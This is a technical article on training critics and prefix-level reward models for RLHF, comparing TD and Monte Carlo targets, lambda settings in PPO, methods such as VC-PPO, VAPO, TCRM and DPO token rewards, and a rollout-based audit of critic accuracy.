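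The equivalence assumes that TD runs to convergence. A PPO critic gets only a few updates on each batch, after which TD values still depend heavily on the critic's starting outputs.

Even with a table, the developer can get more out of a batch by weighting each next token by the policy's known probability instead of its frequency in the batch. Suppose four responses share a prefix about basil. Two continue with "daily" and average 0, and two continue with "when dry" and average 2. Both standard targets lead to a value of 1.0 for the prefix. If the policy chooses "when dry" 80% of the time, weighting the averages by the known probabilities gives 1.6. But this method needs a value for every token the policy might have chosen, and a table has no data for the many that never occur in the batch.

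### What the network adds

A critic is a network, not a table, so it may output nearly the same value for two prefixes that differ only in wording. It then behaves as if they shared a table entry, like C in the merging example. Any statistical advantage TD has over Monte Carlo in text must come from this sharing or from known token probabilities.

Monte Carlo training can also pool data from two answers if the network treats their openings as alike, because both rewards then determine its output for each opening. TD can pool data even when the network treats the openings as different, as long as it treats their continuations as alike. For example, one answer might open with the history of basil and another with a joke before both give the same advice about light and water. If labelers care only about the advice, the network can learn the value of the later prefixes from both answers, and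 TD propagates that value back to both openings.

The same mechanism spreads errors. Suppose a response about rice misreads 14 people as 40 and ends with ordinary instructions for rinsing and boiling. The late prefixes look much like those of a correct response, so the critic may output 0.8 for them. TD then trains the prefix that contains the misreading towards 0.8, while the Monte Carlo target for that prefix is 0. Cheikhi and Russo describe the same risk for the shop, where pooling biases the estimates if the sale rate at the checkout depends strongly on which version people saw.

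With plenty of data, theory favors Monte Carlo. Cheikhi and Russo note that when a limited function approximates the values, the main guarantee for TD is that it converges to a function with a larger mean squared error than Monte Carlo's. Before their work, the usual claim that TD reaches its answer faster rested mostly on intuition and experiments. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers only Monte Carlo targets for the critic and notes that TD-style targets would need an additional bound on their error.

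### How the final reward fades

Many PPO implementations use $\lambda = 0.95$ for both the advantages and the critic's target. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) traces this setting to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards add up along the way and make returns very noisy. RLHF usually gives one score, at the end of the response.

In the formula for the mixed target, the weight of that score shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ with every token between the prefix and the end. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it halves about every 14 tokens:

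| Tokens back from the last prefix | Weight of final reward, λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 1 |

A hundred tokens before the reward, 99.4% of the target comes from the critic's own outputs. Yuan and colleagues describe the reward signal there as essentially zero, which is true of the reward's direct weight in a single target but not of the target itself. If the critic's later outputs are accurate, they carry the information about the reward, so none is lost. If they are inaccurate, the critic mostly learns to agree with its own mistakes.

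### What went wrong on long solutions

Yuan and colleagues ran into this trouble when they trained the language model Qwen2.5-32B to reason at length before answering mathematics problems. An automatic check gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and they used no drift penalty. With the usual PPO settings, the model's responses quickly became much shorter, and its accuracy on AIME problems fell.

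They traced the problem to the critic's starting point. Like most PPO critics, theirs began as a copy of a reward model, which had learned to score only finished responses and tended to give shorter prefixes lower scores. The critic's values therefore rose along the response whether or not the reasoning improved. The advantage formula adds up these increases, so the earliest tokens got the largest positive advantages.

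Rising values can shorten responses. Suppose the model has the same 50% chance of success, for a reward of 1 or 0, whether it answers now or thinks for another 1,000 tokens. The critic's output is 0.1 now and rises steadily to 0.5 over those tokens. If the model answers immediately, the advantage is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average. If it continues, each token raises the critic's output by 0.0004, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ only about the next 20 rises count, so the advantage is about 0.008. PPO then favors stopping, although both choices are equally likely to succeed.

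Yuan and colleagues made two changes and called the result Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). Before training the policy, they froze it, sampled responses from it, and trained the critic on Monte Carlo targets. After this value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed. They also used two values of $\lambda$, keeping it at 1 for the critic's target and lower for the policy's advantages.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) kept both changes and added five others, including a $\lambda$ for the policy that depends on the length $l$ of the response:

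$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

The formula gives a 400-token response the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, a 1,000-token response 0.98, and a 10,000-token response 0.998. The weights on later changes in value then add up to about 5% of the response's length. But at the first token of a long response, the final reward's weight is still only about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion, whatever the length. The training signal for the policy's early tokens therefore depends almost entirely on the critic, so it is even more important to train the critic itself at $\lambda = 1$.

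The percentages of AIME problems solved show how much these choices mattered. The VC-PPO column comes from runs with a shorter limit on response length, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Version | VC-PPO | VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | lower, but no figure given | 11 |
| Without separate λ | 29.4 | 33 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | not part of the method | 45 |
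| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 5 |

Value pretraining matters most in these results, but more of it isn't always better. After 100 steps of policy training, Yuan and colleagues measured 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that the critic overfits after about 100 steps of pretraining.

The evidence on the critic's own $\lambda$ is less clear than the table suggests. When Yuan and colleagues varied the policy's $\lambda$ and kept the critic's at 1, accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The last figure matches the one for the version without separate settings, as do the results on two of the other three reported measures, so that version may have used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. If so, the comparison shows that the policy does better with $\lambda$ below 1, but it doesn't test whether the critic does worse. *VAPO*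 attributes its drop from 60 to 33 to the fading of the reward, which implies that the critic's $\lambda$ was below 1 in that run. This is more direct evidence for Monte Carlo targets, although *VAPO* does not state the value of $\lambda$ that the two networks shared.

The starting problem should carry over to human preferences, because RLHF developers usually start their critics from reward models too. Any score that arrives at the end of a response also fades in the same way. Even in a basil answer of 150 tokens, the score's weight in the first target is only about 0.0005 at $\lambda = 0.95$. For a critic trained on preferences, $\lambda = 1$ is therefore the sensible starting point, but the benefit may differ from the gains in the table. Chat responses are often much shorter than these solutions, so errors have fewer tokens over which to build up. A drift penalty also adds a random amount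 at every remaining token, which makes Monte Carlo targets noisier than they were for Yuan and colleagues.

### The targets compared on preference rewards

An older experiment did use a reward learned from people. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained prefix scorers, which do the same job as a critic, to steer a small language model without changing its weights. The reward model was trained on a public dataset in which people had compared replies for helpfulness and harmlessness.

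They trained one scorer, CD-FUDGE, on the Monte Carlo target and the other, CD-Q, on one-step TD. CD-Q's target was the average of its own outputs over every possible next token, weighted by the known token probabilities. On 1,500 held-out comparisons, CD-FUDGE gave the higher score to the reply that people preferred 62.9% of the time, and CD-Q 63.1%. The standard error is more than one percentage point, so this is a tie. The reward model that both scorers learned from was right 70.9% of the time, so both lost a good part of what it had captured about people's preferences.

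These figures cover only finished replies, where both targets equal the reward. Using the scores to guide generation is a better test of their values for unfinished replies. Mudgal and colleagues had the language model write several candidate blocks of text, kept the block with the highest prefix score, and continued from there. When a larger language model judged the results, replies steered by either scorer beat unsteered replies by a substantial margin. Neither scorer did as well as the simpler method of writing several complete replies and keeping the one with the highest reward.

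The target made a clear difference when the reward was the length of the response. CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's, even on finished responses. When the scorers were used to choose between blocks, CD-Q with 6 candidates did about as well as choosing among 50 complete responses, while CD-FUDGE did much worse. This fits the argument about similarity, because two prefixes on unrelated topics can have the same expected response length, so the network can safely treat them as alike. People's preferences depend on content, which makes it much harder to know which differences can be ignored.

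*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison on small models, with rewards from classifiers or from the language model itself. Its scores measure how far the steered text is from the ideal distribution, so lower is better. One-step training scored 1.52 and Monte Carlo 3.24 on writing toxic stories, a useful test of how well a method finds rare behavior. On filling in 15 tokens before a given ending, they scored 31.4 and 60.9. On one-star reviews they were nearly level, at 0.94 and 1.01.

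The two methods also used different loss functions, so the target may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results are useful to weigh against those from long mathematics solutions. Over 15 tokens, the one-step method passes the reward through only a small number of the critic's own estimates, and averaging over all next tokens removes much of the noise. Over thousands of tokens, it would have to pass the reward through thousands of estimates.

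### Training on every token or only on the last

Monte Carlo training gives a faulty step in a successful response the same label as the good steps around it. Training on so many crude labels could make the network worse at judging the whole response. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using grade-school mathematics and labels that depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

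Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and trained two kinds of verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. One kind made a prediction after every token, always with the whole solution's label as the target, and the other made a single prediction at the end. To compare the verifiers, the researchers sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and checked how often the highest-scoring solution was right.

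The verifier that made a prediction at every token learned more slowly at first but eventually outperformed the one that made a single prediction. It was still improving late in training, whereas the single-prediction verifier soon began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the extra predictions encourage the network to evaluate the reasoning throughout the solution, when it might otherwise memorize the final answer.

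A later experiment in the same work suggests that much of the benefit of predicting at every token may have come from reduced overfitting, which doesn't require accurate predictions in the middle of a solution. Dropout, a standard method against overfitting that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, brought the verifier with a single prediction to a similar level as the token-level verifier, which it helped only slightly. The test ranked only finished solutions, so it can't show whether the predictions in the middle were accurate. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a small verifier worked well on solutions written by a much larger model, and took this as a sign that verifiers may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics.

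## Train prefix scores directly on preference pairs

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss uses only the scores of finished responses, so developers need more than this loss to train prefix scores directly on preference pairs.

### What the ordinary loss leaves open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on finished responses can give an unfinished one any score. Their proof uses the fact that training determines only the total of a finished response's token rewards, so changing the model's score for every unfinished prefix would not change its loss.

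In their example, a reward model outputs zero after every token except the last, where it gives the correct score. This model ranks finished responses correctly, but it is useless for steering a language model as it writes. ARGS, a steering method from Khanov and colleagues (2024), adds a multiple of the reward model's prefix score to the log-probability of each candidate for the next token. If every candidate gets a zero, ARGS has no effect until the last token.

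The theorem describes only what the loss permits. A real network computes all its outputs with the same weights, so learning to score finished responses could also improve its scores for prefixes. Nikulkov measured near-chance accuracy halfway through responses, which suggests that this mostly doesn't happen. A small test with people by Rashid and colleagues also suggests this. They took 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, cut three quarters of the pairs short, and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. An ordinary reward model agreed with their choices 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on summaries cut at 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, and 80% of the time on complete ones. These percentages are very rough because there were only about ten pairs at each length.

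### Let prefixes inherit the label

Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to apply the Bradley-Terry loss to prefixes too. If people preferred response A to response B, the first 20 tokens of A count as having beaten the first 20 tokens of B. For prefixes of length $i$, the loss is

$$L^i = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w^{1:i}) - r_\theta(x, y_l^{1:i})\big).$$

Many of these inherited labels are wrong for the prefix. The losing answer about basil might have opened with the better sentence and gone wrong later. But an opening that appears in many responses gets labels from both winners and losers, and the loss balances them. If two answers open with identical words, the scores for that opening are equal and the loss doesn't change them.

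The resulting scores have a definite meaning. Rashid and colleagues show in a lemma that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model,

$$\sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_1^{1:i}) - r_\theta(x, y_2^{1:j})\big) = P\big(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,\, y_1^{1:i},\, y_2^{1:j}\big).$$

The gap between two prefix scores therefore gives the probability that a person would prefer a finished response starting with the first prefix to one starting with the second, if both continue as responses in the dataset do. This is different from the probability that a person shown only the two prefixes would prefer the first.

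A chance of winning also differs from the expected score that a critic predicts. Suppose responses with opening A always score 0, those with opening C always score 1, and those with opening B score 4 or −4 with equal probability. A and B each beat the other half the time, and C beats A 73% of the time. If each opening had a single Bradley-Terry score, A and B would share the same score, and C would beat B 73% of the time too. But C beats B only 52% of the time, because it nearly always loses to B's good endings and nearly always beats the bad ones.

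No three scores can reproduce all of these percentages, even though the finished responses follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The lemma's proof assumes that a perfect fit is possible. When it isn't, the trained scores are a compromise that depends on which openings the dataset pairs.

Rashid and colleagues tested their scores by using them to steer small language models. To save compute, they trained on a random sample of prefixes, 1.5 to 2 times the number of examples in the original dataset. On summaries of Reddit posts, a separate reward model scored the steered text 2.06 on average, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, when both methods always took the highest-scoring token. Sampling tokens instead raised the average to 2.36, close to the 2.41 of a model trained with PPO. On chat replies, the two methods tied at −0.97, and sampling gave −0.88. With standard errors of about 0.2, the benefit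 of training on prefixes is clear for summaries but not for chat.

### Teach each prefix to predict the final score

Nikulkov gives each prefix a number to predict instead of an inherited win or loss. His method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM, April 2026), keeps the Bradley-Terry loss for finished responses and adds two penalties. Write $r_k$ for the network's output after token $k$, and $r_K$ for its output at the end of the response. The lookahead term pulls every earlier output towards the final one, and the smoothness term pulls it towards the next one:

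$$L_{\text{LA}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{sm}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_{k+1}]\big)^2.$$

The marker sg ("stop-gradient") means that the training code treats the target as a fixed number, so the update moves the earlier output towards the later one and not the reverse. The full loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus 0.01 times the lookahead term and 0.1 times the smoothness term, for both responses in the pair.

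These are the two critic targets from the previous section. The lookahead term is the Monte Carlo loss, with the network's own final score in place of the observed reward, and the smoothness term is the one-step TD loss. Nikulkov proves that the expected final score minimizes both. For the smoothness term, the proof works backwards from the end of the response and holds each later output fixed, as the stop-gradient does in training. Without this restriction, the best $r_k$ would be halfway between the previous output and the expected next one, so a prefix's score would partly depend on the network's output one token earlier.

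Together, the two penalties pull each output towards a weighted average of the final score (weight 1/11) and the next output (weight 10/11). The final score has the same weight at every prefix, whereas in a standard mixed target its weight shrinks with distance from the end.

The target is still the network's own score, so if the network overrates confident answers, it will learn to output high scores as soon as an answer starts to sound confident.

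### How well the halfway scores rank responses

Nikulkov trained on 90% of a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested on the rest. He notes that such labels usually come from human annotators, a prompted language model or both, so the results are not purely about human judgment. The starting models were six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B.

The table shows how often each type of model gave the preferred response the higher score. In each cell, the first percentage is for scores taken halfway through both responses, and the second is for finished responses. The DPO column is for rewards implied by direct preference optimization, which is explained below. TC-λ, which Maystre and colleagues developed for text classification, trains each output on a $\lambda$-weighted mix of later ones. Nikulkov adapted it to preference pairs with $\lambda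 = 0.95$.

| Starting model | Ordinary reward model | DPO | TC-λ | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 / 83.9 | 73.6 / 78.2 | 52.6 / 84.0 | 63.5 / 84.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 / 86.5 | 75.3 / 79.8 | 54.9 / 86.5 | 57.6 / 86.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 / 90.3 | 78.0 / 83.3 | 64.5 / 89.7 | 78.1 / 89.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 / 90.3 | 77.8 / 83.0 | 62.0 / 90.0 | 74.3 / 90.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 / 93.2 | 79.7 / 83.4 | 86.3 / 92.5 | 88.7 / 93.6 |
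| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 / 93.5 | 78.3 / 82.6 | not trained | 88.9 / 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 / 92.6 | 79.8 / 84.4 | 71.7 / 92.3 | 84.7 / 92.5 |

At 32 billion parameters, TCRM raised accuracy halfway through the response from 60.1% to 88.9%, less than five points below its accuracy on finished responses. Accuracy on finished responses never changed by more than 0.6 points. The benefit depends heavily on the starting model, and at 1.7 billion parameters the halfway gain was only about five points. TCRM also beat TC-λ halfway through the response in every comparison, as you would expect if the final score fades from TC-λ's targets in long responses.

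Halfway accuracy compares two different responses, so it can't show whether a score changes at the right places within one of them. A model that scored the better response higher after the opening sentence and then held both scores constant would do very well. The test also cut each response at half its own length, so the longer response was still longer after the cut, and a score that rewarded length would have kept its advantage.

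### What each term contributes

Nikulkov tested the two penalties separately on Llama 3.1 8B. At the weights used in the full method, halfway accuracy was 77.9% with the lookahead term alone, 61.1% with the smoothness term alone, and 84.7% with both. The smoothness term alone reached 82.1% when its weight was raised thirtyfold to 3, but accuracy on finished responses then fell from 92.6% to 91.5%. The term may be weak at low weights because of the well-known slowness of one-step targets.

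Weighting either penalty too heavily hurts performance. When Nikulkov raised the weight of the lookahead term from 0.01 to 0.1, accuracy fell to 66.8% halfway through responses and to 88.3% on finished ones. The network can reduce this penalty by making all its outputs alike, which works against the Bradley-Terry loss.

Nikulkov writes that the lookahead term lowers finished-response accuracy more without the stop-gradient, but his published figures show the opposite. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy was 90.8% without the stop-gradient and 88.3% with it. At a weight of 1, it was 83.8% without and 72.8% with. Unless the labels on the two sets of results were swapped, the case for the stop-gradient in this term is theoretical.

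### Where the scores move

Nikulkov scored three possible answers to a prompt asking for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. One answer had 10 instead of 8. TCRM's score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed, while the ordinary reward model's score jumped around throughout. In another answer, which continued past the tenth number, TCRM's score fell at that point.

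An expected final score should behave like this, because the list can no longer be fully correct once the 10 appears, and each correct number after it leaves one fewer chance for another mistake. The examples are easy to interpret because their errors have exact locations, unlike most faults in a chat response. They can't show how often the scores move for the right reason.

### The scores are only roughly expected values

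Nikulkov tested whether TCRM's outputs were conditional expectations of its final score by dividing each response into 100 positions and making three measurements at each, separately for preferred and rejected responses.

He first looked for bias and found that, early in a response, the outputs were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones. Both gaps shrank towards the end. This doesn't count against TCRM, because correct values show the same pattern when responses are grouped by outcome.

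Nikulkov next measured how far the outputs were from the final score. The squared error fell steadily along the response, as it should, but didn't reach zero, because the score often jumped at the end-of-response token. He explains that until that token arrives, the response could still continue and add right or wrong information. This explanation works when it is unclear whether the response will continue. But if a response is obviously complete, the end token adds almost no information, so a correct value should hardly change.

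The clearest failure was in the third measurement. Correct values have no predictable drift, so the remaining error, $r_K - r_k$, can't be correlated with $r_k$. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, so high scores tended to rise further and low scores to fall further. The scores were too close to their average, and spreading them out would have made them more accurate.

Separating preferred from rejected responses should, if anything, have hidden this problem, because it pushes the correlation in the negative direction. A preferred response with a low score halfway through has usually improved a lot by the end, while one with a high score did not have to improve as much.

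### A frozen critic in PPO

Since TCRM's outputs approximate values, one network can serve as both the reward model and the critic. Nikulkov tried this in PPO with Llama 3.1 8B as the policy and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. In one version, he kept TCRM frozen and read both the reward and the values from it. In another, he added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and trained it to predict the values. In a third, he used TCRM only to initialize an ordinary critic.

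The frozen version reduced peak memory by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes, and the time per training step by 19%. A different reward model scored its responses similarly to those from standard PPO. Nikulkov also had the language model Gemini 3 Pro compare responses from the LoRA version, not the frozen one, with those from standard PPO on 1,000 prompts. The LoRA version won 33.7% of the comparisons and standard PPO won 34.3%. The rest were ties or had verdicts that changed with the order of the responses.

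He applied the drift penalty directly to the policy's loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. If he had subtracted it, the correct values would have included penalties that TCRM had never learned to predict.

The PPO results are limited evidence that the critic's values are accurate midway through a response. Nikulkov used $\lambda = 1$, where errors in the critic make the policy's updates noisier but don't change their average. A critic with mediocre values there could therefore lead to about the same results as an accurate one.

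The same setting may explain an apparent conflict with Yuan and colleagues, who got much better results when they froze the policy and trained the critic first. In Nikulkov's runs, a standard critic took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, but freezing the policy for the first 25 steps made the final model worse. He attributes this to the training data the policy missed while frozen. Yuan and colleagues used a $\lambda$ below 1 for the policy and much longer responses, so a bad critic could do more harm in their runs.

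### The token rewards implied by DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model itself on preference pairs and has no separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but in place of a reward model's score it puts the logarithm of how much more likely the response is under the trained model than under the frozen reference model, multiplied by $\beta$. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so this score is a sum with one term per token:

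$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Each term can serve as a reward for its token. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. If training doubles the probability of "when dry" at some point in the basil answer, that choice gets a reward of 0.07, and if training halves the probability, the reward is −0.07.

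*From r to Q* explains what these terms mean if training succeeds completely. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that gets the highest expected reward after the drift penalty, and $V^*$ its value function, penalties included. Then

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The reward $r$ is zero before the last token, so each earlier token's term is the change in $V^*$ across that token, which is an advantage. The terms for a whole response add up to the response's score minus $V^*$ at the prompt. Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so $V^*$ at the prompt cancels when they are compared.

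The labels still constrain only the totals, but DPO, unlike an ordinary reward model, requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens to add up to 1, so the model can't raise the reward of one token without lowering that of another. If the correct score of every possible response were known, this restriction would leave exactly one way to divide each score among its tokens. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so in practice the division depends on how the network generalizes.

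Even with perfect training, $V^*$ would differ from a critic's value. When the reward arrives only at the end,

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big],$$

which gives extra weight to the best continuations. Suppose the four rollouts from the basil prefix, which scored 2, 2, −1 and 1, came from the reference model. Their plain average is 1.0. The formula gives about 1.5 for $\beta = 1$ and 1.97 for $\beta = 0.05$, almost as high as the best rollout. With a small $\beta$, a mistake costs little if even a modest share of continuations would repair it.

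It also makes more sense to compare the rewards of a response's tokens with one another than with zero. *From r to Q* shows that on text sampled from the reference model, the rewards at a given prefix average $-\beta$ times a measure of how far the two models' predictions differ there. This average is never positive, so even good text can have a long run of slightly negative rewards.

### Do DPO's token rewards find the mistakes?

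The best-known evidence that token scores trained on whole-response preferences can locate errors comes from one example in *From r to Q*. The researchers used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then compared token rewards for two summaries of a post whose writer had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. The first summary was correct, and the second changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The token rewards were lower at both changes and about the same elsewhere. The researchers described this result as qualitative and called for larger studies.

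Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) were less favorable in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset built from AI feedback, and plotted the token rewards for a held-out pair of answers. The task was to give the first number after sorting 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order. DPO gave nearly uniform rewards across the tokens, although several wrong tokens, including "13", got lower ones.

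DPO's loss adds up the token rewards with equal weight, but it doesn't require the rewards themselves to be equal. One very negative reward at "13" and zeros everywhere else, with the same total, would give the same loss. The uniform rewards must therefore come from how the network learned, although Jiang and colleagues attribute them to the loss, arguing that equal weighting treats every token as equally important. A single plot also can't show how common uniform rewards are.

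Nikulkov's table has far more data, although it compares whole responses rather than individual tokens. Halfway through a response, the DPO rewards picked the preferred one 74% to 80% of the time, well above every ordinary reward model. They clearly beat TCRM at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but TCRM was about ten points ahead at 14 and 32 billion. On finished responses, DPO was 6 to 11 points worse than the ordinary reward model at every size. The training setup could explain part of that gap. Nikulkov found DPO unstable in the software he used for the other models, so he had to train the DPO models with different software and a much lower learning rate.

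DPO's scores for unfinished responses therefore contain useful information. But many small, nearly equal token rewards can add up to a score that ranks responses well at the halfway point, so this result is compatible with both the salary example and the flat rewards that Jiang and colleagues found.

### Splitting a score without new labels

Other methods divide the score of a finished response among the response's parts. The preference labels don't determine how to divide it, so each method needs a rule for doing so.

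Chan and colleagues proposed a rule in 2024 that requires no extra training. As Nikulkov describes it, they divide the reward model's score among the tokens in proportion to the last token's attention weights, which the network uses to combine information from earlier tokens. This assumes that a token's attention weight reflects how much it affects the score. Attention weights are never negative, so every token in a response with a positive score gets a positive share, even those in a false statement.

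*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), short for reward redistribution, gives each token the change in an ordinary reward model's output across that token. The token rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. Li and colleagues assume that an ordinary reward model naturally evaluates the text so far at every token. According to Rashid and colleagues' theorem, the training doesn't guarantee this.

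PPO nevertheless often did better with these rewards. On a question-answering dataset with LLaMA-7B, the average reward was 3.48 with RED, 1.46 with plain PPO and −0.43 with the attention method. GPT-4 preferred RED's answers to the starting model's in 59.5% of comparisons, and preferred plain PPO's to the starting model's in 33.5%. With the newer LLaMA3-8B, RED had almost no advantage over plain PPO in GPT-4's judgments. It beat the starting model more often than plain PPO did (44.5% to 38.0%), but it also lost more often (31.5% to 25.5%).

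These gains don't require meaningful token rewards. A classic reinforcement learning result, which Li and colleagues cite, shows that adding to each reward the change in any function of the state leaves the best policy unchanged. At $\lambda = 1$, this addition doesn't affect the advantages once the critic has adjusted to it, because it shifts the return and the value of a prefix by the same amount. RED's benefit must therefore come from a lower $\lambda$ or from changing what an imperfect critic has to learn.

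Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards. The noise was as large as the rewards' normal variation within a response, and they adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. PPO with these noisy rewards still beat plain PPO. They present this as a sign of robustness, but it also means better PPO results are poor evidence that the rewards identify the right tokens.

### Larger pieces of text

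Single tokens may be too small to score sensibly, since many are only parts of words. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) score short phrases instead. They start a new segment wherever the language model's prediction of the next token is especially uncertain, because the rest of a phrase is usually easier to predict than its start. The reward model scores each segment, and training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the responses' average segment scores.

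The method adds the assumption that a response's score is the average of its segment scores. Yin and colleagues chose averaging after looking at examples from their dataset, where the preferred responses seemed better on average, and they say that other datasets may need a different rule. A labeler might reject a 20-segment answer about medicine because of one dangerous sentence. Under averaging, that sentence accounts for only a twentieth of the score, so the network has to score it extremely low or lower the scores of harmless segments too.

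Yin and colleagues then trained Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, with PPO and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's, after adjusting for length. The win rate was 31.1% with segment rewards, 27.8% with token rewards and 27.1% with a single reward for the whole response. When they used an ordinary reward model to score the segments, the win rate fell to 14.4%, below the 18.9% of the model before PPO, and the average answer shrank from 1,473 characters to 691.

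This seems to conflict with RED's result, since both used an ordinary reward model to score partial responses. The results may differ because RED rewards changes in the score, which add up to the final score whatever the intermediate outputs are. In Yin and colleagues' formulation, each segment's reward is the reward model's output, so meaningless intermediate outputs change the total that PPO maximizes. If most of those outputs are negative, the policy can raise its total by stopping early.

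In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) use the change in score over each sentence as that sentence's reward. Adding up these changes with equal weights gives an ordinary reward model, because the intermediate scores cancel. Their model therefore learns a weight for each sentence. The weight depends on how closely the model's internal representation of the text up to that sentence matches its representation of the whole response. They assume that a sentence matters more if the text up to that point is close in meaning to the full response.

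Unequal weights bring the intermediate scores into the loss, but not always in a sensible way. Suppose a response has two sentences with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and let $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the scores of the prompt, the text after the first sentence and the finished response. The total is

$$0.3(r_1 - r_0) + 0.7(r_2 - r_1) = 0.7r_2 - 0.4r_1 - 0.3r_0.$$

The score after the first sentence has a negative coefficient in the total, so training can raise a preferred response's total by lowering that score, even if the first sentence was good. Qiu and colleagues report a 2.7% improvement over an ordinary reward model on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. RewardBench compares only finished responses, so a model could score higher on it while giving individual sentences the wrong rewards.

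## Check the critic against sampled continuations

Running rollouts from every prefix during training would take too much compute, but running them from a few hundred prefixes is enough to check whether a critic's values halfway through a response are right.

### How to run the audit

Freeze the policy and the critic at the same checkpoint. Keep the sampling temperature and length limit from training, because changing either one changes the correct values. Let the policy answer a set of prompts, and choose prefixes at several points in each response. From each prefix, sample many continuations with the same policy, score every finished response with the training reward, and average the scores. Then compare the critic with these averages in three ways:

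- Absolute error is the distance between the critic's output and the rollout average.
- Ranking accuracy needs several alternative next steps from the same prefix, each with its own rollouts. It measures how often the critic gives the highest value to the step with the best average.
- Direction accuracy uses two prefixes of the same response. It measures how often the critic's value and the rollout average move the same way between them.

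A critic can rank next steps correctly but estimate their values poorly, or the reverse. If its outputs are all 0.1 too high, it still ranks the steps perfectly. If it gives a value of 0.50 to two steps worth 0.52 and 0.48, it is off by only 0.02 on each but can't rank them.

Direction accuracy also needs a baseline, because guessing doesn't always score 50%. Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.9 and the next sentence settles the outcome. The value then rises to 1 nine times out of ten and falls to 0 once. Its average change is zero, as it should be, but a critic that always predicts a rise gets the direction right 90% of the time, regardless of the sentence's content.

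### How many rollouts it takes

If the reward is 1 or 0 and the true chance of success is $p$, the average of $n$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The difference between two such averages, one for each prefix, contains the noise of both, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large when the prefixes have the same success rate.

| Rollouts per prefix | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.9 | Standard error of a difference, both at p = 0.5 |
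|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With nine rollouts at each of two prefixes, a real drop of 0.1 between them is less than half a standard error. With about 200 at each, it would be two standard errors.

The noise also makes a good critic look worse than it is. At a prefix with a true value of 0.5, a perfect critic's estimate would be within 0.05 of the rollout average about 88% of the time with 256 rollouts, but only half the time with 20.

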